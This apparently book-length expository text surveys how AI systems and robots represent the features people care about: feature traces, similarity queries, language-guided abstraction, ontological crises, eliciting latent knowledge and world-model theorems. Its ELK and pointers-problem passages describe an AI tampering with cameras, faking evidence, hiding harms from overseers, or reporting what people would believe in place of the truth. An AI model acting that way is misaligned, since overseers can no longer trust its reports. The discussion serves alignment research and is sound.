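Whether a probe finds information can depend on where researchers place it. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, asked a model which way an arrow pointed between two labelled shapes in a diagram. It answered correctly 53.9% of the time, barely above chance. Probes on single positions in the image encoder also did poorly, but probes inside the language model could read the direction at the words of the question that named the two shapes. Early versions of the probes had succeeded by picking up colours without finding the right shape, so the researchers fixed this by adding diagrams in which the shape or arrow in question was absent.

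A more practical test is to retrain progressively larger parts of the network on data in which the feature and the easier cue vary independently, then check accuracy on new examples where the two conflict.

| Result | Likely explanation | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A new last layer is enough | The feature was encoded but had too little weight | Keep the new layer |
| Retraining the later layers is enough | Earlier layers encoded the feature, but it did not reach the output in usable form | Fine-tune the later layers on the same data |
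| Only retraining the whole network works | The feature was unencoded, or mixed with the easier cue | Train the representation itself |
| Nothing works, but people can identify the feature from the same input | The network or the data may be inadequate | Try more labels or a larger network |
| Nothing works, and people cannot identify it either | The feature may be unobserved | Add a sensor or another source of information |

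The second and third results need careful interpretation because retraining many layers can itself add an encoding, as fine-tuning seems to have done in the supernova simulation.

For the hospital assistant, the test could start with pairs of requests that differ only in one line of the allergy record. If the assistant approves both doses while a probe reliably separates the allergic patients from the others, the hospital can try training on such pairs before looking for more medical data. The pairs should include drugs whose names don't reveal that they are penicillins, so the assistant cannot succeed by matching the word "penicillin" in the record to the drug's name.

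## Finding and adding missing features

A robot that cannot explain a person's push may avoid learning the wrong lesson from it, but it still needs the missing feature to do what she wants. Someone or something has to notice the gap, work out what kind of gap it is and supply the feature. Then the robot has to relearn its reward. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that connects these steps, called feature-expansive reward learning.

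Some researchers teach a robot features separately from the reward because a demonstration mixes the two. If a person carries a cup around a laptop once, a robot that works from raw joint positions could conclude that she wants to protect the laptop, keep the cup upright or move in curves. A robot that already has a feature for distance to the laptop has far fewer explanations to consider, so a single demonstration or push may be enough to set the feature's weight.

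### Teaching one feature by moving the arm

The robot estimates its confidence in a correction from how efficiently the push changed the features it knows. If that confidence falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature. Otherwise, it adjusts its weights as usual.

The person teaches a missing feature with *feature traces*. In each trace, she moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, without letting the feature get stronger on the way. To teach closeness to a laptop, she starts with the cup directly above the laptop and moves it sideways until it is far enough away, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions. She never has to give the feature a number, which people do unreliably.

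The average trace in the experiments has 31 states, which gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 pairs in which the feature should be stronger in the earlier state. A small neural network φ learns from these pairs using the Bradley-Terry formula, with feature values in place of rewards.

For every ordered pair, training pushes the model to predict with probability close to 1 that the feature is stronger in the earlier state. Order alone would allow the feature's value to fall from 10 to 8 along one trace and from 3 to 0 along another, even though both start above the laptop. A second term in the training objective therefore pushes the probability towards 0.5 for any two starting points and any two end points. If a trace has to start or end at an intermediate feature value, the person can specify that value as a percentage.

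The robot then adds φ to its list of features with a weight of 0 and applies the usual update to the push that started the process. This changes the weight of φ, and the robot replans its path.

### Tests with experts and non-experts

Bobu and colleagues taught a real robot arm six features and compared each learned function with the true formula at 10,000 positions within the arm's reach. Four traces were enough to teach height above the table and closeness to a stationary laptop. A feature that penalized moving above or between two objects needed more traces, and the network learned only its general shape.

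Accidental correlations misled the network even when the person taught one feature at a time. The full description of the scene contained 97 numbers, many redundant, and the network often relied on the wrong ones. The researchers cut the input to 36 numbers and then trained each feature on only positions or only orientation. They left larger inputs, such as images, to future work.

In a study of non-experts, 12 people with technical backgrounds dragged a simulated arm with a mouse to give ten traces for each of three features. The learned features had far lower errors than an untrained network (p < 0.0001). Their errors did not differ significantly from those of features that experts taught (p = 0.096), but a study this small could easily miss a real difference. The researchers told the participants which features to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people can identify a missing feature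 themselves.

The main comparison was with an end-to-end neural network, which learned the reward directly from demonstrations. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave this network more recorded states, since a demonstration contained about twice as many as a trace. When only one feature was missing, they also gave it the features the robot already had.

| What the robot had to learn | Who taught the features | Accuracy of the reward, compared with end-to-end learning |
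|---|---|---|
| One missing feature | Expert, real arm | Better (p < 0.0001) |
| One missing feature | Non-experts, simulated arm | Better (p < 0.0001) |
| Every feature, one at a time | Expert, real arm | Better overall (p < 0.0001) |
| Every feature, one at a time | Non-experts, simulated arm | No significant difference |

In the two tests with non-experts, the end-to-end network had an advantage because it still learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. In the third row, the two methods produced equally good behaviour when the reward depended only on height above the table, and the benefit appeared when the reward combined two or three features. The last row shows that errors in several badly taught features can cancel the benefit. Bobu and colleagues suggest checking a new feature before keeping it, either by testing whether it explains the original push or by showing the person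 what the robot has learned.

### A feature that exists but fails in a new place

Asking for a new feature after every unexplained push can create new problems. Suppose the laptop was always in the middle of the table during training, so the robot's "laptop" feature responds to the middle of the table. Someone moves the laptop to the left and later pushes the arm away from it. The robot cannot explain the push, so it asks for traces and learns a second feature for the left of the table. After five such moves, it has six features for one concern. If a vase now stands where the laptop used to be, a push away from the vase fits an old laptop feature perfectly, and the robot learns the wrong lesson with high confidence.

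In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023), the robot first checks whether it already has a feature that explains a person's push. For each object, it works out how far the object has moved since training and shifts both its planned path and the corrected path back by that distance, as if the object had never moved. It then tests whether any existing feature would explain the push on the shifted paths.

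Their simulation had a laptop, a vase and a learned feature for each. Near the laptop's new position, both features were 0 along the planned and corrected paths, so neither could explain the person's push. After the shift, the laptop feature totaled 20.13 on the planned path and 18.6 on the corrected one, while the vase feature stayed at 0. The smallest push that would have lowered the laptop feature by that amount matched the person's actual push, so the robot could be confident that she cared about the laptop. It then made the feature follow the laptop, without needing new traces, by subtracting the laptop's displacement before computing the feature.

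| Confidence with the features as they are | Confidence after the shift | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Not needed | The feature works but may have the wrong weight | Adjust the weight |
| Low | High for one feature | The feature exists but did not move with its object | Shift the feature |
| Low | Low for every feature | The feature is missing | Ask for traces |

The last diagnosis is the least certain. Confidence can also stay low because the robot's model of how people push is wrong, or because it had too little data to learn the feature well, and Lourenço and colleagues leave both cases open. Their method also assumes that each push concerns one feature. They demonstrate it in a single simulated scene, so we don't know how often it would give the right diagnosis in a cluttered kitchen.

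### Asking which behaviours are alike

A person must know which feature is missing to give a trace. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this requirement by having people watch three recorded movements and pick the two most alike. Someone who cares about the laptop will tend to pair two movements that stay clear of it, even if the arm takes quite different routes, and doesn't have to explain the choice.

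A network turns each movement into a short list of numbers. Training brings the chosen pair closer to each other than to the third movement. For a movement A, its partner P and the odd one out N, the penalty is

max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + m, 0),

where d is the squared distance between two lists and m is a margin. With m = 1, distances of 3 to the partner and 2 to the odd one out give a penalty of 2, whereas distances of 1 and 4 give none. Once the representation is ready, the robot learns each person's reward from ordinary comparisons.

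The method needs many answers. In a simulation with four relevant features and 2,037 input numbers per movement, a representation trained on 100 answers predicted preferences no better than an untrained network. With 1,000 answers, it did better than all the alternatives tested. Representations trained on preference comparisons were often worse than untrained ones, possibly because they had picked up accidental correlations.

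Bobu and colleagues then collected 100 similarity answers from each of ten people about movements that differed in two features. The representation trained on all 1,000 answers predicted these features about twice as well as an untrained network. It also improved predictions of the participants' preferences (p = 0.025), and predictions still improved when the researchers left a person's similarity answers out of training (p = 0.043). The gains were smaller than in simulation. Some participants found it hard to weigh the two features against each other, for example when one pair of movements matched in height and another in distance from the laptop.

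### Letting a language model choose what matters

People can often describe a task more easily than they can demonstrate its features. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that starts from a request such as "bring me a fruit". Software lists the objects in the camera image, and the language model GPT-4 decides which matter for the task. The software then blanks out everything else, and the robot learns from demonstrations using the simplified images.

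In simulated tasks with 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures, robots trained this way outperformed standard imitation with 10 to 50 demonstrations. They also coped better with new colours and added distractors. In a user study, 18 people took significantly less time to check GPT-4's selection than to write one by hand (p < 0.001). A real four-legged robot learned two tasks from one demonstration each and completed them consistently. Most of its failures occurred because the captioning software could not describe an object that the vision software had found.

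This method selects features from a list but cannot add one that the vision software doesn't detect. If GPT-4 wrongly dismisses a feature, the method also removes it from the image before the robot learns anything. Peng and colleagues also tested a version that guards against this by keeping the original image alongside the simplified one. They acknowledge that some features, such as relative position, are hard to put into words or to assign to a single object.

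People also leave things out of their descriptions. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) proposes inferring the unstated preference from differences in how people behave. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), a language model compares a demonstration with a worse trajectory and names features that might explain the difference. The robot relearns its reward with those features, and the process repeats.

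*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken or written corrections to revise the list of features and demonstrations to set their weights. Merker and colleagues had a robot ask about features that vary widely across demonstrations. In a simulation and a study with a real arm, they found that these targeted requests led to more accurate rewards than random ones. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) examines how a robot should resolve its uncertainty once it has found features that vary this way. It assumes that the robot already has a list of candidate features, so it addresses how to choose among known features, not how to discover new ones.

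### Keeping goals as a growing list of text

An agent that works in language can do without a fixed list. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends the assistance game, in which a person knows the goal and an agent has to infer it. In the usual version, the person has one unchanging goal from a known set. In the paper's *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, the person has a set of goals written in plain text, and the set can grow or shrink during the conversation. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to "vanilla cake for 12" and then add "no dairy". The agent's reward is the number of current goals it has satisfied.

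Exact inference over all possible sentences is impossible, so a language model approximates it. After each exchange, the model proposes new sets of goals and drops unlikely ones. It then compares the remaining sets in pairs, judging which is more probable given the conversation. A set's score is its share of points won, so a set with 6 points for wins and 2 for losses scores 6 / 8 = 0.75. The agent acts on sets with high, stable scores and can ask about the others.

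In a test with 30 multiple-choice questions, the model was better at picking the right goal from a list than at thinking of it. When the list of candidate goals included the right answer, comparing candidates in pairs found it every time, while asking the model for the likeliest goal or for probabilities worked 56% to 63% of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, the pairwise method's success rate fell to 33%, about the same as the other methods tested.

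In simulated shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of the method matched or outperformed agents that used only the conversation or a summary of it, but cost slightly more per round. Language models did most of the grading, and human ratings agreed well with theirs on parts of the shopping and household tasks.

Ma and colleagues assume the agent can observe everything relevant about its environment except the person's goals. That assumption fails for a shopping agent whose product listings omit the ingredients. Writing "no dairy" on the list would tell the agent what matters, but it still couldn't find out whether a particular cake mix contains milk.

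### When the sensors never carry the information

Teaching can even hide a missing sensor. Suppose a carer tries to teach "food on spoon" to a feeding robot that receives only its joint angles and the positions and angles of the spoon and head. If the carer removes the soup a little at a time while the spoon stays still, the robot receives the same input in every state of the trace. The predicted probability stays at 0.5 for each pair of states, and the average training error cannot fall below ln 2, or about 0.69, however many traces the carer gives. This high error is at least a clear sign of a problem. But if the carer empties the spoon by tipping it, its angle predicts the order of the states and training succeeds. The robot now has a feature labelled "food" that measures tilt, so it treats a level, empty spoon as full.

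If neither the latest observation nor the robot's history reveals the feature, the remaining options are to add a sensor, ask someone who knows, or default to an action that is safe either way. Suppose the soup is too hot one time in ten, and the robot's camera cannot detect its temperature. Serving at once is worth 1 if the soup is cool enough and −20 if it isn't. Waiting a few minutes makes the soup safe but lowers the meal's value to 0.5.

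| What the robot does | Average value per meal |
|---|---|
| Serves at once | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1 |
| Always waits | 0.5 |
| Asks the carer, at a cost of 0.2, and waits only if the soup is hot | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.75 |
| Uses a thermometer and waits only if the soup is hot | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 |

The thermometer is the best option if it costs less than the alternatives over its lifetime. Asking is better than always waiting if the carer has checked the soup and the penalty for each question is below 0.45. But a robot that asks every time takes up someone's attention at every meal, as with asking for help in blind spots. Always waiting needs neither a sensor nor a carer, but the robot's programmer must already have known that hot soup is dangerous.

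### What each method asks of people

In their review of robot representations, Bobu and colleagues conclude that more structured representations support better performance but always take more human effort. The kind of effort also differs.

| Source of the feature | What the person does | Amount in the experiments | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature traces | Moves the arm from strong to weak | About 10 traces per feature | Identify the feature and show it changing gradually |
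| Shifting an existing feature | Pushes the arm | One push | Notice that the path is wrong |
| Similarity questions | Picks two of three recordings | 1,000 answers from ten people | See the feature in the recordings |
| Language-guided selection | Describes the task and may edit the list | One description, plus demonstrations | Put the feature into words, or recognize it in a list |
| Goals from dialogue | Talks with the agent | Up to 30 rounds | State the goal, or confirm it when asked |

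These experiments used different tasks and measures of success, so the amounts of human input are only roughly comparable. The similarity study used 1,000 answers and had two features, height above the table and closeness to a laptop. Both were among the features that non-experts taught with ten traces each. However, the answers were easier to give than traces and produced a representation that also worked for people who had not contributed to it.

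Some features are hard to teach with any of these methods. Bobu and colleagues mention comfort, which people may recognize but not know how to demonstrate, and hard limits, which have no gradual change to trace. The ready-made input "scratched" that fixed the scratching robot would also be difficult to teach with traces, because it depends on how the point of contact moves over time, while their method learns features of a single state.

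All of these methods also need a person who can tell that something is wrong. If a carer watches the feeding robot on a video that doesn't show the floor, they have no reason to push the arm when food falls, so the robot's confidence never drops and it never asks for a trace. The review recommends tools that let people inspect and correct a robot's representation before the robot is used, for example by showing them situations labelled with the robot's own features. A carer who sees labels for the spoon and the mouth but none for spilled food could then add the feature before the first meal, if they think of spills.

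## When the model's concepts differ from human ones

A model can predict the world well and still have no single variable for something people care about. Suppose a household robot predicts everything from the positions of atoms. Those positions may determine whether someone in the room is in pain, but the robot has no variable for pain. It retains this information, but the overseer lacks a translation from the robot's concepts into human ones.

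### Goals defined in an outdated model

An agent can face this problem with its own goal, as de Blanc showed in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). Suppose an agent has to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its designers define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent later adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has no obvious way to apply the goal. The designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the agent's model of the world changes, but de Blanc objects that the agent might then manipulate its reward signal.

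de Blanc instead proposes a function φ that turns each state s of the new model into a probability distribution over the states t of the old one. The agent then scores new states by

new score(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × old score(t), with the sum running over all old states t.

A computer search looks for φ and a translation in the other direction, favoring pairs that let each model simulate the other. If a state from the new model is translated into the old model, an action is taken there and the result is translated back, it should roughly match what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

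In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it thinks has four squares, then discovers that the corridor has five. The best result from ten searches matched the ends of the two corridors and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares. So the right-hand end scores 1 and every other square scores 0, as one would hope.

The result is less clear if the old goal was to stand on the second square from the left. The same φ gives the new second square a score of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. Whether the middle square should get half credit depends on why the designers wanted the agent on the old second square, and their reason can't be inferred from the structure of the two models.

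de Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states and the same sensors and actions, and it is too slow for large models. It also always produces an answer, because φ has to match every new state with some mixture of old ones, even when the old goal referred to something that doesn't exist.

### Values that refer to a person's own model

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, describes the same difficulty for human values. People care about things they infer from their senses, such as trees, cars and other people. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. People want others to *be* happy, not just to look happy, and they care about people they will never meet. They can also care about things that may not exist, such as the happiness of ghosts. The pointers problem is to find which things in the world, or in another model, correspond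 to the latent variables in a person's model, and to say what makes a correspondence correct.

An AI that uses the person's own model of the world may make poor predictions, but the things the person values may not be defined in a better model.

Ordinary feedback does not remove the difficulty. Suppose an AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some, there is a mass killing in a remote country, but the pictures show it only if it made the news. The AI may then learn to keep killings out of the news, much as RLHF can teach an agent to hide what its overseer would dislike. If people rank the AI's actions instead, they have to predict the consequences, and someone who lived before modern biology could not judge a plan that involved genetic engineering. People's choices also cannot show how much they value the happiness of anyone their choices never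 affect.

### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies a case in which the model already has the information people need. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, receives camera images and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. Another part searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those plans might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor has to account for the tampering to predict the video correctly, but the video doesn't show it.

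Christiano and colleagues consider training a *reporter*, an extra output that reads the predictor's internal values and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Training could produce either of two reporters:

- The *direct translator* finds the answer in the predictor's own information and puts it into human terms. If the predictor records what occupies each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond.
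- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | What people conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | It is there | It is there | It is there |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | It is there | It is gone | It is there |

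People can reliably label only cases like the first two, where both reporters answer correctly, so both reporters have zero training error no matter how many of these cases people label. If some perfectly faked videos end up in the training data, people will label them wrongly, and the human simulator will fit those labels better than the translator.

A probe trained on human labels has the same weakness. It may detect "people would think the diamond is there" instead of "the diamond is there". Researchers can tell the two apart only with examples where people are fooled and the researchers know the truth.

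They could create some by having one person tamper with the camera, try to fool the others and then label the result. Training on these examples would penalize a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter could simulate a more careful viewer, who checks for every trick a human could think of. That reporter would pass training and fail only when the AI used a trick no human understands.

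Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider choosing between reporters by criteria other than their answers. One proposal is to penalize complexity. This should favor the translator, which needs only the definitions of a few concepts, over the human simulator, which must contain a whole model of how people reason.

The counterexample is a predictor whose concepts are far from human ones. Suppose that simulating a human takes 100 units of complexity for any predictor. Translating from a predictor that works with solid objects takes 20 units, and each further layer of detail adds 30, so translating takes 50 units for molecules, 80 for atoms and 110 for fields. The penalty selects the human simulator for the last predictor, because translating from fields takes more than 100 units.

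Christiano and colleagues do not consider this example realistic. They worry more about messy concepts that are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours. They found it harder to rule out limiting the translator's computation time as a solution, because the translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. But this would work only if the training questions were so hard that simulating a human would take a lot of computation.

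"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" deliberately rejects a method if there is even one plausible case in which it would fail, so its counterexamples don't show that training would usually produce a human simulator. The report also considers it possible that language models mostly use the same concepts as people.

### Modelling the overseer's concepts

Lang and Forré try to work out what the overseer believed when giving feedback, rather than asking the model for information it has. As with the carer who could hear splats, a learner with this information can sometimes correct the feedback, even when the overseer sees everything but misunderstands it. In one of their examples, a reviewer rates code and sometimes misses security flaws. Suppose the reviewer gives a program 3 points without noticing its flaw, but gives −7 to another program, identical in every other relevant way, after noticing the flaw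 there. The learner can infer that the reviewer deducts 10 points for the flaw and correct the first rating from 3 to −7.

This requires a model of the overseer's features, which nobody can write down exactly, so Lang and Forré ask when another model can take its place. A replacement *covers* the true model if every reward the true model allows has a counterpart in the replacement that gives each trajectory the same value and predicts the same feedback. The replacement may allow more rewards than the true model, so more of them may fit the feedback. But if only one way of valuing trajectories fits the feedback, it is the correct one.

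One worked example has a hand and a button in opposite corners of a two-by-two grid. At each of three steps, the hand moves or presses, and pressing earns 1 if the hand is on the button. The overseer watches from below and sees each object's column but not its row. They can see when the hand presses, but not a move that leaves it in the same column.

The overseer doesn't care how the scene is rotated or reflected, so only three positions matter to them: the hand is on the button, beside it or diagonal to it. Call the values of pressing in these positions *on*, *beside* and *diagonal*, and suppose the learner knows that nothing else earns a reward. Three recordings with one press each are then enough:

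- The hand presses at the first step. It must still be diagonal to the button, so the overseer values the recording at *diagonal*.
- The hand moves into the button's column and then presses. It must be directly above or below the button, so the value is *beside*.
- The hand moves into the button's column, appears to stay still for a step and then presses. It may have moved onto the button or bumped into either of two walls. If the overseer considers these equally likely, the value is ⅓ × *on* + ⅔ × *beside*.

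The overseer's ratings are 0, 0 and ⅓, so *on* must be 1.

A learner that allows a separate reward for each of the 16 arrangements of hand and button cannot reach this conclusion. It could add 2 to the value of pressing in one arrangement where the hand is beside the button, and subtract 2 in its top-to-bottom mirror image. The overseer, who watches from below, cannot tell these two arrangements apart, so the predicted feedback stays the same, but an agent trained on this reward might press beside the button instead of on it. Requiring equal rewards for rotated and reflected versions of an arrangement solves the problem. The learner's model then covers the overseer's, even though it still uses 16 arrangements where the overseer thinks in terms of three positions.

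For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose taking the features from a large pretrained network:

1. Give the network what the overseer saw, and adapt it so that its internal values reflect what the overseer would believe.
2. Fit a linear function that predicts the overseer's ratings from those values.
3. Apply the same function to the internal values of the original network when it receives the whole trajectory.

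The method deliberately simulates a human while it learns the reward, then switches to the network's own information to score behaviour. The switch works only if both versions of the network encode the overseer's concepts in the same linear way. Linear probes for moral and harm-related features provide some evidence of this encoding, but researchers tested them mostly on text whose labels people could check.

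Lang and Forré call adapting the network the most speculative part of their proposal. If the overseer only lacks information, the network needs no adaptation, because it will lack the same information when it receives the same view. If the overseer has the information but can't understand it, they suggest prompting the network to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. However, a prompt may change what the network writes without changing what it encodes. The overseer must also notice each kind of problem at least occasionally, as the reviewer did with one security flaw.

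The original network must be capable enough to encode the relevant facts. If the overseer cares whether a mathematical conjecture is true, for example, the network's internal values must encode the answer. A network that could find a proof after a long search might still not encode the answer when it first reads the conjecture.

### Whether capable systems come to share human concepts

Translation would be easier if capable systems developed human concepts on their own. Wentworth gives a reason to expect this for some concepts, and researchers call the idea natural abstraction. For example, trees are found in many places, and examining one reveals something about others, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could benefit from having the concept of a tree.

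This argument applies to concepts that help with prediction. Whether a stone is a diamond or glass helps to predict how hard it is, but whether it is the owner's original diamond or an identical replacement may predict nothing the AI will ever measure. Learning such concepts also helps a language model predict what people write, but so does learning what a person would say, which is what the human simulator does.

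In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) cites. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even between image models and text models. Huh and colleagues found that larger models were more alike in which inputs they represented as similar. Reblitz-Richardson's finding that moral foundations had a similar arrangement in two different architectures is consistent with the hypothesis.

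Agreement between models is only indirect evidence of agreement with people. Two models could agree about nearly every pair of images and still both treat a real diamond and a perfect fake as the same. The Othello models that Vafa and colleagues tested shared a tendency to group different boards that allowed the same next moves, although a player would care about the difference. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) predicts that different models will represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on what helps them predict and decide.

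### What capable agents must encode

Two theorems give firmer reasons to expect capable agents to encode certain facts. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes good decisions after each of a large set of changes to its environment. The paper proves that, for almost all decision tasks of the kind it studies, someone who knows the agent's choices after every such change can reconstruct a causal model of the environment.

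The driver who cannot see ambulances shows how the proof works. Suppose researchers make an ambulance appear with probability q and otherwise leave the road as it is. If the natural probability of an ambulance is p, the total probability is q + (1 − q)p. A driver who knows about the change and chooses optimally will start pulling over when this total passes 1/101. If the driver switches at q = 0.0049, the researchers can infer that p is about 0.005.

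The theorem covers only variables that directly or indirectly influence the agent's own reward. Suppose the overseer also cares about residents whom the traffic wakes, but the driver's reward ignores them. The best action for that reward is the same however many people are asleep nearby, so an observer can't tell from the driver's choices whether it encodes them. The driver might encode them for some other reason, but the theorem doesn't require it to. If the designers include the residents in the reward, the theorem can apply to them too.

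A slightly suboptimal agent may also miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt exclude tasks in which the agent's action affects its reward by changing the environment, which rules out most robot tasks. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work that extends the result to such tasks.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that do act on their environment. Their agent observes the whole state and can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals. It succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The researchers offer it a choice between two incompatible goals, and its first action indicates which one it is more likely to achieve. From many such choices, they can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

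√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose n is 101 and δ is 0.1. If a movement spills the food half the time, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the truth. If it spills the food once in a thousand times, the error can be as large as 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself. A capable agent may therefore treat a rare accident as impossible. If an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, we can't infer these probabilities from its choices.

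This theorem could cover food on the spoon even if only the overseer cared about it, because each state includes everything in the environment. But it assumes the agent is competent at a very wide range of goals, including goals about food, and a robot that is reliable only at moving the spoon to the mouth is not. The theorem also assumes the robot observes the food. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment, but no agent can encode a difference that never affects anything it observes.

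Neither theorem guarantees that an agent uses human concepts. Richens and colleagues recover a table of probabilities for moving between states, and the table would be just as accurate if the states were labelled only with numbers. A carer with this table would still need to find out which numbered states have food on the spoon.
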